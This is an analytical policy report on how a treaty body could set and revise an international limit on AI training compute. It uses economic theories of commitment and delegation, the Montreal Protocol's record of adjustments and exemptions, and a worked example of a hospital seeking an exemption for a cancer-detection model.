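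In the two-period version, the government chooses a policy in each period, and people's first-period decisions depend partly on the second-period policy they expect. By the second period, those decisions have been made, so the government ignores the effect of its second-period policy on them. The best plan at the outset would have included that effect. The two approaches lead to the same policy only if people do not respond to expected policy, or if their response doesn't affect welfare.

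A compute limit could create the same temptation. Suppose that raising the limit would bring benefits of 50 billion dollars and an expected harm of 40 billion, and that developers would first have to spend 20 billion on data centres. The project would lose 10 billion overall, so it should not go ahead. Once the data centres exist, though, the 20 billion cannot be recovered, so the body compares only 50 with 40 and raises the limit. Developers who foresee this, and expect to earn more than 20 billion from the larger systems, will build the data centres in advance.

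A body that can only lower the limit cannot give in to pressure to raise it. But the parties can still amend the treaty, and they will face the same pressure to put idle data centres to use, so the strength of the commitment depends on how hard the treaty is to amend. Under the agreement by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China can each block an increase, whether it comes from the technical body or from an amendment, so taking away the body's power to raise the limit would do little to strengthen the commitment. It would do much more under the If Anyone Builds It draft, where eight Council votes can raise the limit but any party can block an amendment.

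Another, more direct remedy is to stop developers from adding capacity that they have no lawful reason to have under the present limit. In the flood-plain example, the problem arises because no law forbids building there. The 2025 treaties would track AI chips and monitor large clusters, and they could also stop this extra building.

Kydland and Prescott use patents as a second example, which counts against one-way authority. Once an invention exists, society would gain by cancelling the patent and letting everyone use the invention. But if inventors expected that, they would invest less in inventing. The government therefore has to promise a reward and keep the promise even after the invention exists.

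A treaty may need to include a promise of this sort about safety research, because developers will have more reason to fund and publish such research if good results can earn them a higher limit. A body that can only lower the limit cannot offer that reward, while a body with complete discretion can offer it and then break the promise once the research is public. The most credible arrangement would be to write the conditions for an increase into the treaty beforehand, which requires giving the body the power to raise the limit and restricting how it uses that power.

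Kydland and Prescott favour simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them. They would allow the rules to change, but through institutions that make changes slow and difficult except in emergencies. For example, they suggest that new rules take effect only after two years. A treaty could apply this delay only to increases and let cuts take effect at once. In the data-centre example, two idle years might reduce the benefits from 50 billion to less than 40. The body would then have no reason to raise the limit even after developers had built, so developers would have no reason to build.

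Another remedy is to choose cautious officials. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) cites Rogoff's 1985 result that a central banker who cares more about inflation than the public does can reduce the commitment problem in monetary policy. A Director-General who was more worried about AI than most governments are might do the same for a compute limit. But the parties would have to keep choosing such people, and a government that wanted a higher limit could campaign for a different candidate.

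### How much freedom to give a biased body

One-way authority makes most sense if the body's judgement is systematically biased. Its staff might sympathise with the developers they deal with every week, or its members might want their own countries' companies to grow. Economists have a theory of how much freedom someone delegating a decision (the principal) should give to someone who knows more but wants something slightly different (the agent). In this problem, which Holmström set out in 1977, the principal cannot pay the agent to act as the principal wants, and can only decide which choices to permit.

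In the standard case, the right decision is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the agent knows where. The agent prefers a decision higher than the right one by a fixed amount *b*. The agent and the principal each suffer a loss equal to the square of the distance between the decision made and the one they want, so an error twice as large is four times as bad.

If *b* is less than one half, the principal does best to let the agent choose freely up to a cap of 1 − *b*. Call the cap *c*. The agent chooses the cap whenever the right level is above *c* − *b*. In those cases the right level is spread evenly between *c* − *b* and 1, so the best single level for the principal is the midpoint, (*c* − *b* + 1)/2. Setting *c* equal to that midpoint gives *c* = 1 − *b*.

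For the treaty, 0 could stand for a limit of 10^23 FLOP and 1 for a limit of 10^25, on a logarithmic scale. If *b* is 0.2, the body always wants a limit about 2.5 times higher than the states would choose if they knew what it knows. The best cap is 0.8, or about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Rule when *b* = 0.2 | States' average loss |
|---|---|
| The body chooses freely | 0.040 |
| The body chooses freely up to 0.8 | 0.029 |
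| The treaty fixes the limit at 0.5 for good | 0.083 |

The cap removes about a quarter of the loss caused by giving the body complete freedom. Fixing the limit permanently is much worse than either option, because it uses none of the body's knowledge.

This result supports a treaty ceiling but not permanent cuts. Under a ceiling, the body can still raise or lower the limit, up to the ceiling. Suppose the right level is 0.3 at one review and 0.7 at the next, because safety research has made progress. With a ceiling of 0.8, the body sets 0.5 and later 0.8, which is 0.1 too high. If it can only lower the limit, it sets 0.5 and has to stay there, which is 0.2 too low at the second review. A lower-only rule in effect replaces the ceiling with the body's last choice, although a low choice at one review is no evidence that the body has become more biased.

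A series of reviews is a different problem from a single decision. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2007) models a principal who deals with one short-lived agent after another, much as a treaty's members would deal with successive Directors-General. In this model, when the bias is small, a threshold is still the best rule for almost all distributions of the right decision.

#### Where a cap is the right rule

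Later work relaxed the special assumptions of the standard case. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, showed that free choice within a single range is best when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. According to Ball and Gao, Melumad and Shibano had already found in 1991 that the principal may do better to offer only two fixed decisions if the bias changes sharply with circumstances. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* finds that even when the principal does not know what the agent wants, one cap for all agents is still best, provided that the principal minds large errors sufficiently more than small ones.

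World trade rules already use ceilings. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agree on maximum tariffs, known as bindings, and many charge less. A government that has lowered its tariff may generally raise it again up to the binding. In *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps*, Amador and Bagwell (2013) explain this as a delegation problem. Each government knows privately how much pressure it faces from industries that compete with imports, and tends to set tariffs higher than would be best for all governments together. Amador and Bagwell identify conditions under which a cap is the best agreement available.

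Room to raise a limit can do harm even when there is a ceiling, as the tariff case also illustrates. Amador and Bagwell cite an estimate by Bouet and Laborde that world trade would fall by 9.9 per cent if the major economies raised their tariffs to the bindings. States should agree to a compute ceiling only if they would accept a limit that high, since the body may one day go back to it. The treaty could still set the opening limit below the ceiling, for example at 10^24 FLOP with a ceiling of 4 × 10^24, so that the body could relax the limit even if it had never lowered it.

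#### Where the model fits AI badly

The most obvious problem is that the standard case treats errors in both directions alike. If setting the limit too high is *k* times as bad as setting it too low by the same amount, the best cap by the same calculation is 1 − *b*√*k*. With *b* at 0.2 and *k* at 9, the cap falls from 0.8 to 0.4, or about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. At *k* = 16 it falls to 0.2, and because the body always wants a limit at least that high, it has no real choice left. Strong enough fear of catastrophe therefore leads to a low ceiling, and eventually to a fixed limit, rather than to a limit that starts high and can only fall.

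The states also have to know roughly where the right level could lie, and MIRI describes its own figure as a gamble. The range shifts as algorithms become more efficient. If efficiency triples in a year, a ceiling of 4 × 10^24 FLOP permits models that would have taken 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train at the start, which is above the range the negotiators considered. Unless the restrictions on algorithmic research work very well, the ceiling would have to fall on a schedule or adjust to measured efficiency.

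The body could instead be biased toward a lower limit than the states want, because safety officials may get the blame for a disaster but little credit for the medicines a larger model helps to find. The mirror image of the standard result then applies, and the states set a floor at *b* and let the body choose any figure above it. Authority only to lower the limit would suit such a body particularly badly, because it could cut as far as it liked and only an amendment could raise the limit again.

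Finally, the body has to pay for research to learn the right level, and Ball and Gao show that this can change the best rule. An agent with little control over the decision has little reason to learn about it. The principal may therefore rule out the choice that an uninformed agent would make, to give the agent more reason to learn. When research is very costly, it can even help to permit one decision well above the normal range, which the agent will use only after learning that the right level is very high. These unusual rules matter less for a treaty than the general point about incentives. A body that can only lower the limit gains little from finding out that larger systems are safe, so it has less reason to fund the research that would show this.

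### What happens to honest mistakes

Even an unbiased body will misjudge the safe level, and if it can only lower the limit, its mistakes will not cancel out. Suppose the safe level stays at 10^24 FLOP for ten years and the body makes a new estimate each year. The estimates are right on average, and their errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard error of half an order of magnitude. In about two years out of three, the estimate is within a factor of 3.2 of the safe level.

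If the body can only lower the limit, and does so whenever an estimate comes out below it, the limit follows the lowest estimate so far. Among ten independent estimates drawn from a bell curve centred on the right level, the lowest is on average 1.54 standard errors too low. With a standard error of half an order of magnitude, that puts the limit about 0.77 orders of magnitude too low, or at roughly a sixth of the right level. More reviews make this error larger on average, even though each one adds information.

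| Number of reviews | Limit that follows the lowest estimate, as a share of the right level | Standard error of the average estimate, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 38% | 0.29 |
| 5 | 26% | 0.22 |
| 10 | 17% | 0.16 |
| 20 | 12% | 0.11 |

A body that can both raise and lower the limit should still base it on all the estimates, not just the latest one. If it adopts the latest estimate each time, the limit is too high half the time, and in those cases by a factor of about 2.5 on average. Averaging ten estimates reduces the standard error to about 0.16 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.4.

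Defenders of one-way authority could point out that a plain average is still too high half the time, while the lowest estimate is too high only if all ten are, which has a chance of 1 in 1,024. But the body can get the same protection by subtracting a margin of 0.49 orders of magnitude from the average. The limit is then about a third of the right level instead of a sixth, so the world can train systems with nearly twice as much computation for the same risk.

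A body that can only lower the limit could also make smaller errors by averaging its evidence before each cut. But if the first few estimates were unusually low, it could not raise the limit again after later ones corrected them.

These figures depend heavily on the errors being independent. If every review uses the same tests and the same theory of what makes a system dangerous, the estimates will tend to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose half of the variance is common to all ten estimates. The lowest estimate then ends up 0.54 orders of magnitude too low, and averaging only reduces the standard error to 0.37. The chance that even the lowest estimate is too high rises from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 11. A one-way rule protects much less against a shared mistake than it appears to, and the body would do better to pay for different kinds of tests.

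Algorithmic progress reduces the accumulated error. If efficiency triples every year, the safe level in FLOP falls by about 0.48 orders of magnitude between reviews, so an estimate that is too low this year soon becomes about right, and then too high. With the same errors, a limit set at the lowest estimate so far would be only about 0.12 orders of magnitude too low on average, or three quarters of the right level. The accumulated error is therefore serious mainly if the treaty succeeds in stopping algorithmic progress. It would be even larger if safety research raised the safe level over time, because a body that can only lower the limit could not raise it to match.

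A treaty ceiling removes most of the error if the negotiators chose a good figure. If the ceiling were at the right level of 10^24 FLOP and the body averaged its ten estimates, the limit would end up about 0.06 orders of magnitude too low on average and could never be too high. If the negotiators chose 10^23 instead, all ten reviews might show that the ceiling was ten times too low, but the body could not raise the limit above it. The parties would then have to amend the treaty, unless they had already given the body a harder procedure for going above the ceiling.

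## How does the Montreal Protocol tighten limits and grant exemptions?

Since 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol have revised its limits at seven of their meetings, and none of the revisions needed ratification to take effect. The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office within the United Nations Environment Programme, lists them all in *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*, the latest from 2018. Most made the treaty stricter. But the treaty does not forbid loosening, and the members have loosened the rules a few times, usually by permitting a specific use of a chemical without changing the limit.

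The best-known chemicals the Protocol restricts are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and aerosols, and halons, used to put out fires. The Protocol limits each country's production and consumption to a percentage of their levels in a base year, which is 1986 for the first CFCs and halons. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports. Some chemicals do more damage per tonne than others, so countries multiply each tonnage by the chemical's ozone-depleting potential before adding them up. Developing countries follow later schedules.

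### The power in Article 2(9)

Article 2(9) lets the parties change the amount and timing of the cuts for any chemical the treaty already covers. They can also change the ozone-depleting potentials and, for some chemicals, the global warming potentials. The current wording, in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, requires them to base these decisions on an expert assessment. Expert panels report at least every four years. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel studies whether substitutes exist and what they cost.

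Every party must receive a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties then have to try for consensus. If they fail, two thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, provided that they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed ones. If 110 developing and 40 developed countries vote, for example, the adjustment needs 100 votes, but 20 developed countries can block it.

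After the parties adopt an adjustment, the UN Secretary-General notifies every government, and six months later the adjustment binds all parties, including any that voted against it. The parties adopted the latest one in Quito on 9 November 2018. According to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018), the notice went out on 21 December and the change took effect on 21 June 2019.

The parties can add new chemicals only by amendment, not by adjustment. A meeting in Copenhagen in November 1992 used both procedures. The adjustments took effect ten months later, on 22 September 1993, and the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* describes them as binding on all parties. The amendment came into force on 14 June 1994 (United Nations Treaty Series, 1994), at first only for the states that had ratified it. In October 2013 the Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol was still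 urging some governments to ratify amendments from 1997 and 1999.

If an amendment added a chemical to the Montreal Protocol, later adjustments to that chemical's limits bind only the states that ratified the amendment, so the phrase "binding on all Parties" is slightly too broad. A treaty that limited only training computation would have this problem only if the parties later amended it to control something new.

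The 1987 voting rule favoured large users of the chemicals. An adjustment needed the support of two thirds of the parties voting, and those parties had to account for at least half of total consumption. Overturning one planned cut required more support. CFC use was to fall to 50 per cent of the 1986 level from July 1998 unless two thirds of the parties, with at least two thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. Under the wording of the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's original *Article 2*, countries with just over a third of consumption could have kept that cut in place, while making a new cut required countries with at least half.

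That is an early example of an asymmetric rule, in which cancelling a cut takes more agreement than making one. The parties replaced the whole schedule in 1990, before the rule could be tested.

### How far the limits fell

The table shows the limits for developed countries as a percentage of base-year levels. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) are milder substitutes for CFCs, and methyl bromide is a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil and stored crops.

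| Chemical | Original limits | First adjustment | Later adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 80% from July 1993, 50% from July 1998 | 1990: 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 | 1992: 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 |
| Halons | 100% from 1992 | 1990: 50% from 1995, zero from 2000 | 1992: zero from 1994 |
| Methyl bromide | 100% from 1995 | 1995: 75% from 2001, 50% from 2005, zero from 2010 | 1997: 75% from 1999, 50% from 2001, 30% from 2003, zero from 2005 |
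| HCFCs | 65% from 2004, 35% from 2010, 10% from 2015, 0.5% from 2020 | 1995: a smaller base figure | 2007: 25% from 2010, 10% from 2015, zero from 2020 except for 0.5% until 2030 |

The CFC figures for 1990 and 1992 come from the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex I* (1990) and the *Annex I* (1992) that replaced most of it. Between July 1993 and the end of 1999, the 1987 schedule would have let a developed country consume, in total, 4.75 times as much CFC as it used in 1986. The 1990 schedule cut this total to 2.95 times its 1986 use, and the 1992 schedule cut it to the amount used in 1986, leaving aside exemptions.

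The Copenhagen revisions also brought forward the phase-out of two solvents. They limited methyl chloroform to 50 per cent in 1994 and carbon tetrachloride to 15 per cent in 1995, and cut both to zero in 1996, according to the British government's Global Atmosphere Division in *Summary of Revisions to the Montreal Protocol* (1993).

The 2007 adjustment mattered most in developing countries. The old rule let them use unlimited HCFCs until 2016, then held consumption at its 2015 level until a complete phase-out in 2040. The new schedule, in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex III* (2007), caps consumption from 2013 at the average for 2009 and 2010. The cap falls to 90 per cent of that average in 2015, 65 per cent in 2020, 32.5 per cent in 2025 and zero in 2030, except for an average of 2.5 per cent a year for servicing old equipment until 2040. From 2016 to 2039, the new schedule permits about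 8.7 years' worth of consumption at the 2009–2010 average. The old rule permitted 24 years' worth at the 2015 level, which would probably have been higher.

The earlier base period also weakened a bad incentive. When 2015 was the base year, a country that used more HCFC in 2015 earned a higher limit for the next 24 years. In 2007 the parties agreed to move the base to 2009 and 2010, which left countries much less time to raise their limits this way.

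### Do adjustments only tighten?

The Protocol's wording does not create a ratchet, though this history is easy to read as proof of one. Article 2(9) refers to "further adjustments and reductions", and the word "adjustments" would be redundant if every adjustment had to be a reduction. Someone arguing for a ratchet could answer that "further" implies more movement in the same direction. The 1987 text supported that argument a little, because it spoke of adjustments and reductions "from 1986 levels", which suggests that nobody could go above those levels. The current text omits the phrase, perhaps only because other chemicals have different base years.

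The parties' conduct shows better than the wording that an adjustment can loosen a limit. In 1987 they agreed to cut CFCs to 80 per cent of 1986 levels from July 1993. The 1990 adjustment deleted that step, so the limit for the eighteen months from July 1993 rose from 80 to 100 per cent. The same text keeps the annual rate at 100 per cent between July 1991 and December 1992, but states the limit as 150 per cent because the period lasts eighteen months.

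The parties dropped the first step, the 80 per cent limit, in exchange for a full phase-out by 2000. The old schedule had stopped at half. They tightened the limits again two years later, so the looser limit applied for only six months. Overall, the trade was good for the ozone layer. A body that could only tighten limits throughout the schedule couldn't have made it, because it couldn't have dropped the 80 per cent step.

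Other adjustments tightened a limit and widened its exemptions at the same meeting. The 1990 schedule cut CFCs to zero from 2000, with no exemption for essential uses. In 1992 the parties moved the date forward to 1996 and added that exemption. For methyl bromide, the 1995 text allowed exemptions for "critical agricultural uses". In 1997 the parties brought the phase-out forward by five years and dropped the word "agricultural" from the exemption (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, and the later adjustments printed with it).

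The 1995 meeting also lowered the ozone-depleting potential assigned to methyl bromide from 0.7 to 0.6. This makes no difference for a chemical with its own limit, because the base-year figure shrinks by the same proportion as current use. But if several chemicals shared a limit, lowering the potential of one would let countries use more of it without changing the official percentage.

#### The 2018 adjustment

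The clearest loosening is the most recent. From 2020 developed countries had to stop consuming HCFCs, apart from 0.5 per cent of the base figure each year until 2030. In 1995 the parties had restricted this remainder to servicing refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment that already existed. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed by the Thirtieth Meeting of the Parties* added three more uses:

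- servicing fire-protection equipment that existed on 1 January 2020
- solvents for making rocket engines
- medical sprays for burns

The parties widened the permitted uses but kept the 0.5 per cent cap. They also added a clause, with no numerical cap, that lets them approve whatever production or consumption is necessary for uses they agree are essential. The same changes apply to developing countries for the period after 2030.

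The panel had reported in 2018 that fire-protection servicing and some niche applications still needed HCFCs. The parties had agreed in 2007 to consider essential-use exemptions by 2015, so this change came late but was not a sudden retreat. In the accompanying *Decision XXX/2* (UNEP Ozone Secretariat), the parties encourage substitutes for the rocket and burns uses and ask the panel to report on stocks and alternatives in 2023 and 2027.

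The member governments can loosen limits as well as tighten them, but they have used the power to loosen sparingly. One reason may be that the evidence kept favouring stricter limits. The ozone hole was serious and substitutes turned out to be available, so there was rarely a case for going back. The record is therefore weaker evidence about what would happen if research supported looser limits. Because all the member governments made these decisions together, under a demanding voting rule, the record is also of little help in predicting how a small council or a technical secretariat would behave.

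Under Article 2(11), any party may on its own adopt stricter measures than the Protocol requires, but not laxer ones.

### How a state gets an essential-use exemption

The parties set the rules for essential uses in 1992, at the same meeting that moved the CFC phase-out date to 1996. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25*, a use is essential only if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, including its cultural and intellectual life. There must also be no available substitute that is technically and economically feasible and acceptable for health and the environment.

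New production for a use that passes this test is allowed only if the users have taken all economically feasible steps to minimise the use and its emissions. Existing stocks, including recycled material, must also be too small or too impure to meet the need.

Only a state can apply, so a company has to persuade its own government first. The government sends its nomination to the Secretariat at least nine months before the meeting that will decide, or six months for halons. The panel and its specialist committee then recommend how much the state needs, of what quality and for how long. They also consider how users could reduce emissions, where users could find existing supplies and how to bring substitutes to market sooner. Their report is due at least three months before the meeting. A working group of the parties discusses it, and the full Meeting of the Parties decides.

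Each approval covers a specific quantity in specific years. The panel must also keep reviewing which uses are still essential, so a government that wants to continue has to make its case again. The amounts can be tiny. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Essential-use exemptions approved by the Meetings of the Parties* lists 25 kilograms (0.025 tonnes) for the European Union in one category.

Repeated review doesn't guarantee that exemptions shrink. In the same table, the United States has six annual exemptions for methyl chloroform, starting at 59.7 tonnes and ending at 58.4. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's index of decisions lists exemptions for CFC-113 in the Russian aerospace industry at every yearly meeting from 2010 to 2014. Aerospace users with one proven process and strict safety requirements may have few alternatives, or they may just be good at making that case.

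### Asthma inhalers

The largest essential use was the metered-dose inhaler, which used CFCs to propel a measured amount of medicine into the lungs. According to UNEP, hundreds of millions of patients relied on inhalers, and no CFC-free replacements existed when developed countries phased out CFC aerosols in 1996. So the parties granted an exemption.

CFC use in inhalers kept rising for a year after the ban. *Succes for the Replacement of CFCs by HFCs in Pharmaceutical Aerosols* (2015), a fluorocarbon industry article, puts the peak at around 10,000 tonnes in 1997. The European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(1998)603* (1998) gives a similar figure for about 500 million inhalers a year, or some 20 grams each. For 1999 the parties approved about 9,090 tonnes across all the CFC types listed in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VI*, including about 3,900 tonnes for the United States.

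The American exemption shrank slowly at first and then very quickly:

| Year | CFCs approved for the United States, tonnes |
|---|---|
| 2002 | 3,450 |
| 2003 | 3,270 |
| 2004 | 2,975 |
| 2005 | 1,902 |
| 2006 | 1,100 |
| 2007 | 1,000 |
| 2008 | 385 |
| 2009 | 282 |

Developing countries reached their own CFC deadline in 2010, and some then needed exemptions too. China's exemption was 972 tonnes for 2010, 741 for 2011, 532 for 2012 and 389 for 2013. Argentina's fell from 178 tonnes to 107 in two years, and Bangladesh's from 157 to 40 in three. The last inhaler exemption was China's 183 tonnes for 2015.

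World use in 2013 was about 300 tonnes, less than China alone had permission to use. An exemption sets a maximum, and users may not need all of it.

The parties did not treat every inhaler as essential. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) noted in a proposed rule that the parties had never exempted the production of CFC inhalers for nasal steroids, because patients had alternatives. CFC sprays for asthma could therefore continue after 1996, while very similar nasal sprays lost their supply of CFCs. This is probably the best sign that the panel and the parties applied the test to individual products rather than accepting whatever the drug industry wanted.

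The panel and the working group had recommended an exemption of 246 tonnes of CFCs for South Africa's inhalers in 1999. Then the parties reclassified South Africa as a developing country, and it withdrew the request. It no longer needed an exemption because it now had a later deadline, although patients' needs had not changed.

By 2003 the parties were trying to end exemptions for CFC inhalers. They adopted a decision on closing inhaler nominations, the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XV/5*, which cites an urgent need to speed up the phase-out and recognises that governments have final responsibility for their citizens' health. When the parties approved China's last exemption, they asked governments to consider banning new CFC inhalers from the market, even if drug regulators had already approved them.

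Twenty years is a long time for a temporary exemption. Some of the delay was unavoidable, because a new propellant can change how much medicine reaches the lungs, so companies had to develop and test the replacements. It is hard to tell whether they could have finished in ten years, because no country stopped supplying the old inhalers to asthma patients that early.

### Halons and existing stocks

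Halons had the earliest deadline, the start of 1994. Users had strong arguments for an exemption, because a fire on an aircraft or in a control room can kill people. But at their 1993 meeting the parties approved no new halon production for 1994. They concluded that most applications had alternatives and that stored and recycled halon could supply the rest.

The rule on existing stocks mattered most here. Fire-fighting systems hold their halon unused for years, so a country that closes down old systems can recover the gas and send it to users who still need it. The decision stopped factories from making more halon while enough was already available, but it still allowed people to use halon. CFCs for inhalers were harder to get from existing stocks, because spraying releases them and the drug makers needed pharmaceutical-grade material.

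Russia is the only party with halon exemptions in the Secretariat's table. Its exemptions fell from 352 tonnes to 300, 255, 160 and 90 over five years.

### The looser test for methyl bromide

Farmers inject methyl bromide into the soil before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. Few people would call this essential for the functioning of society, so in 1997 the parties created a separate exemption for critical uses, with criteria in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6*.

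| | Essential uses | Critical uses of methyl bromide |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of the use | Necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society | Lack of the chemical would cause significant market disruption |
| Who judges the importance | The parties, after a recommendation by the panel | The state that wants the exemption |
| Substitutes | None that is feasible and acceptable | None that is feasible for this user and suits the crop and circumstances |
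| Work on substitutes | The panel recommends what would speed them up | The state must show that research programmes are in place |

The parties asked the panel to check the claims about substitutes, emissions and stocks, but not the claim about market disruption, so a government could decide for itself whether its growers would be harmed enough. The test for substitutes was also looser than under the rules for essential uses, because a method that worked in one region did not count in another if it failed in the soil or climate there. But the duty to show research programmes was stricter than anything in those rules.

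Two further provisions let farmers and traders avoid the procedure. Methyl bromide used to kill pests in traded goods, in quarantine and pre-shipment treatment, doesn't count towards a country's limit. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/7*, a government facing an emergency need only notify the Secretariat to use up to 20 tonnes, and the panel reviews the use afterwards.

#### The exemptions of 2005

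The chemical's phase-out in developed countries took effect on 1 January 2005. Scoop's *Parties Move To Protect World's Vital Ozone Layer* reports that the parties exempted just over 12,150 tonnes for that year at a special meeting in March 2004, and just over 2,600 more in Prague in November. It gives consumption in 1991, the base year, as about 63,800 tonnes. Developed countries therefore had permission to use about 23 per cent of base-year consumption in the first year of a zero limit, compared with a limit of 30 per cent in 2004. The 1991 figure probably includes developing countries, in which case the exemptions were a larger share of developed countries' own base-year consumption and the reduction from 2004 was smaller.

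The United States was the largest applicant. It asked for close to 40 per cent of its 1991 consumption, more than the 30 per cent limit it had been under the year before, and the parties approved most of the request. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2005) authorised the last 611 tonnes of the approved amount, drawn from existing stocks, three weeks before the end of 2005.

The amounts then fell, and the parties approved just over 11,700 tonnes for 2006, about 18 per cent of the 1991 figure. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVII/9* records that some governments had authorised much less for 2005 than they could have and had also reduced their quantities for 2006. Later decisions required national phase-out strategies and asked for techniques that keep the gas in the ground, such as covering the soil with nearly impermeable plastic sheets. Governments also had to report their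 stocks in a standard form.

But the exemptions lasted for years. American growers still had one in 2016, according to EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone*. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/9*, from 2018, notes large reductions in nominations but still approves critical uses for 2019 and 2020, fifteen years after the phase-out date.

#### Did the exemptions reward delay?

Critics can argue that the exemptions rewarded growers for not preparing. A grower who paid for a substitute before 2005 had to compete with neighbours who had waited and kept using methyl bromide. An industry that had done little to prepare could also truthfully claim that losing methyl bromide would disrupt its market, so its inaction helped it pass the test for an exemption. The American request fits this complaint well. The United States asked for more in the year of the ban than its limit had allowed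 the year before, so its growers can hardly have been planning for the ban.

Defenders of the exemptions can reasonably argue that governments accepted an earlier deadline because they knew they could ask for exemptions. If so, the bargain cut pollution substantially. Until 1997 the treaty would have allowed developed countries 50 per cent of their base-year consumption each year from 2005 to 2009. Even with the exemptions, they received about 23 per cent in 2005 and 18 per cent in 2006. Governments adopted the deadline and the criteria for critical uses at the same meeting, which makes a connection plausible but does not show that the criteria had to be so generous.

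The scientific case was also strong enough to have persuaded some governments anyway. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Report Of The Ninth Meeting Of The Parties* includes an address in which the speaker called the evidence for an earlier phase-out "compelling". On balance, having an exemption probably made the deadline acceptable, but letting each state judge market disruption for itself probably made the exemptions larger and longer than necessary.

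Methyl bromide damages the ozone layer gradually, so an over-generous exemption delays the layer's recovery but doesn't cause a sudden disaster. The parties could therefore risk granting overly large exemptions for a few years while they found out which growers really had no substitute.

### How producers and users responded

Companies may expand before an expected limit arrives, as in the data-centre example from the last section. The Protocol's drafters guarded against this by restricting when a country could count the output of an unfinished CFC factory towards its base-year production. Construction had to have begun, or a contract had to exist, before 16 September 1987, the day of signature. National legislation also had to have provided for the factory before 1 January 1987.

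Developing countries had more room to expand. According to the address at the 1997 meeting, consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals had recently doubled in some of them, although a freeze was less than two years away. Economic growth may explain much of this. But the parties based production limits in those countries on average production from 1995 to 1997, so a country could get a higher limit by producing more in those years. They reduced this incentive by capping the base for the main CFCs at 0.3 kilograms per person and by choosing the base period in September 1997, when most of it was over.

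Once limits applied, producers could transfer production rights between countries as long as the combined total stayed within the limits. This let companies close some factories and concentrate output in others. The limits also led to smuggling, which the same address described as needing urgent attention. This was predictable, because developing countries could still make CFCs legally after developed countries had stopped.

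Drug companies switched their inhalers to new propellants called hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). The European Commission found in 1998 that alternatives were becoming available across the European Community, and UNEP credits two decades of coordinated work for affordable versions of every inhaled treatment. The essential-use test helped here in a way that the critical-use test did not. Once one company sold an adequate CFC-free inhaler, its rivals could no longer claim that their CFC products had no substitute, which could help end the exemption they relied on. A strawberry grower's success with a new fumigant threatened other growers' exemptions much less, because they could say that their soil was different.

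The HFCs that replaced ozone-depleting chemicals do not destroy ozone, but they are strong greenhouse gases. To control them, the parties had to amend the Protocol in 2016. They could not use the faster adjustment procedure because HFCs were not yet on the treaty's lists.

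## Could exemptions for essential uses work for AI training?

The Montreal Protocol's test for essential uses would work fairly well for an AI model with one narrow purpose. It would work badly for a general-purpose model, because it doesn't require anyone to assess what else the product could do. The ozone negotiators had no reason to require this, since a gram of CFC from an asthma inhaler does the same damage as a gram from a can of hairspray.

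The criteria published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat translate into four questions about a training run. Is the purpose necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society? Could a smaller or narrower model do the job? Has the developer kept the computation as low as it reasonably can? Would an existing model be enough?

### A request from a group of hospitals

Suppose the limit is 10^24 FLOP and a group of hospitals applies to use 3 × 10^24 to train a model that finds early cancers on CT scans. The request is invented, but its size is realistic. Scher and colleagues give the same figure for DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose Chinese model. The hospitals have 25 million scans, and their software cuts each one into about 400,000 small patches, or 10 trillion in all. The planned model has 50 billion weights. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each piece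 of data, so the run needs 6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A thousand H100s would finish it in about five weeks.

Finding cancer early is a health purpose, but it is harder to establish that the extra computation is necessary for it. The hospitals can gather evidence on this by training smaller models within the limit. Suppose a trial model trained with 10^22 FLOP misses 20 per cent of early cancers, one trained with 10^23 misses 16 per cent, and one trained with 10^24 misses 12.8 per cent. Each tenfold increase in computation cuts the misses by a fifth. If the trend continues, the proposed model will miss about 11.5 per cent, so the exemption would help doctors find roughly 1.3 more cancers in every hundred. That is a real benefit, and the treaty body can assess it from the trial results instead of relying on the hospitals' assurances.

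The hospitals may not need one large model. They could train separate models for the lungs, the liver and other organs. The treaty limits each run separately, so six models of 5 × 10^23 FLOP each would be lawful, although together they would use as much computation as the proposed run. The body's experts could ask for a comparison on the same scans. Under the ozone rules they would also consider the regulatory status of the alternatives, which matters if doctors already have permission to use one of them.

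The hospitals could also shrink the run. Neighbouring slices of a CT scan look very similar, so the hospitals might lose little by dropping a fifth of the patches. With 8 trillion patches and 20 billion weights, the run would need 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the limit. The ozone rules also require users to minimise emissions. The nearest equivalent to an emission here is a leak of the finished weights, so the application should explain who will hold them and how.

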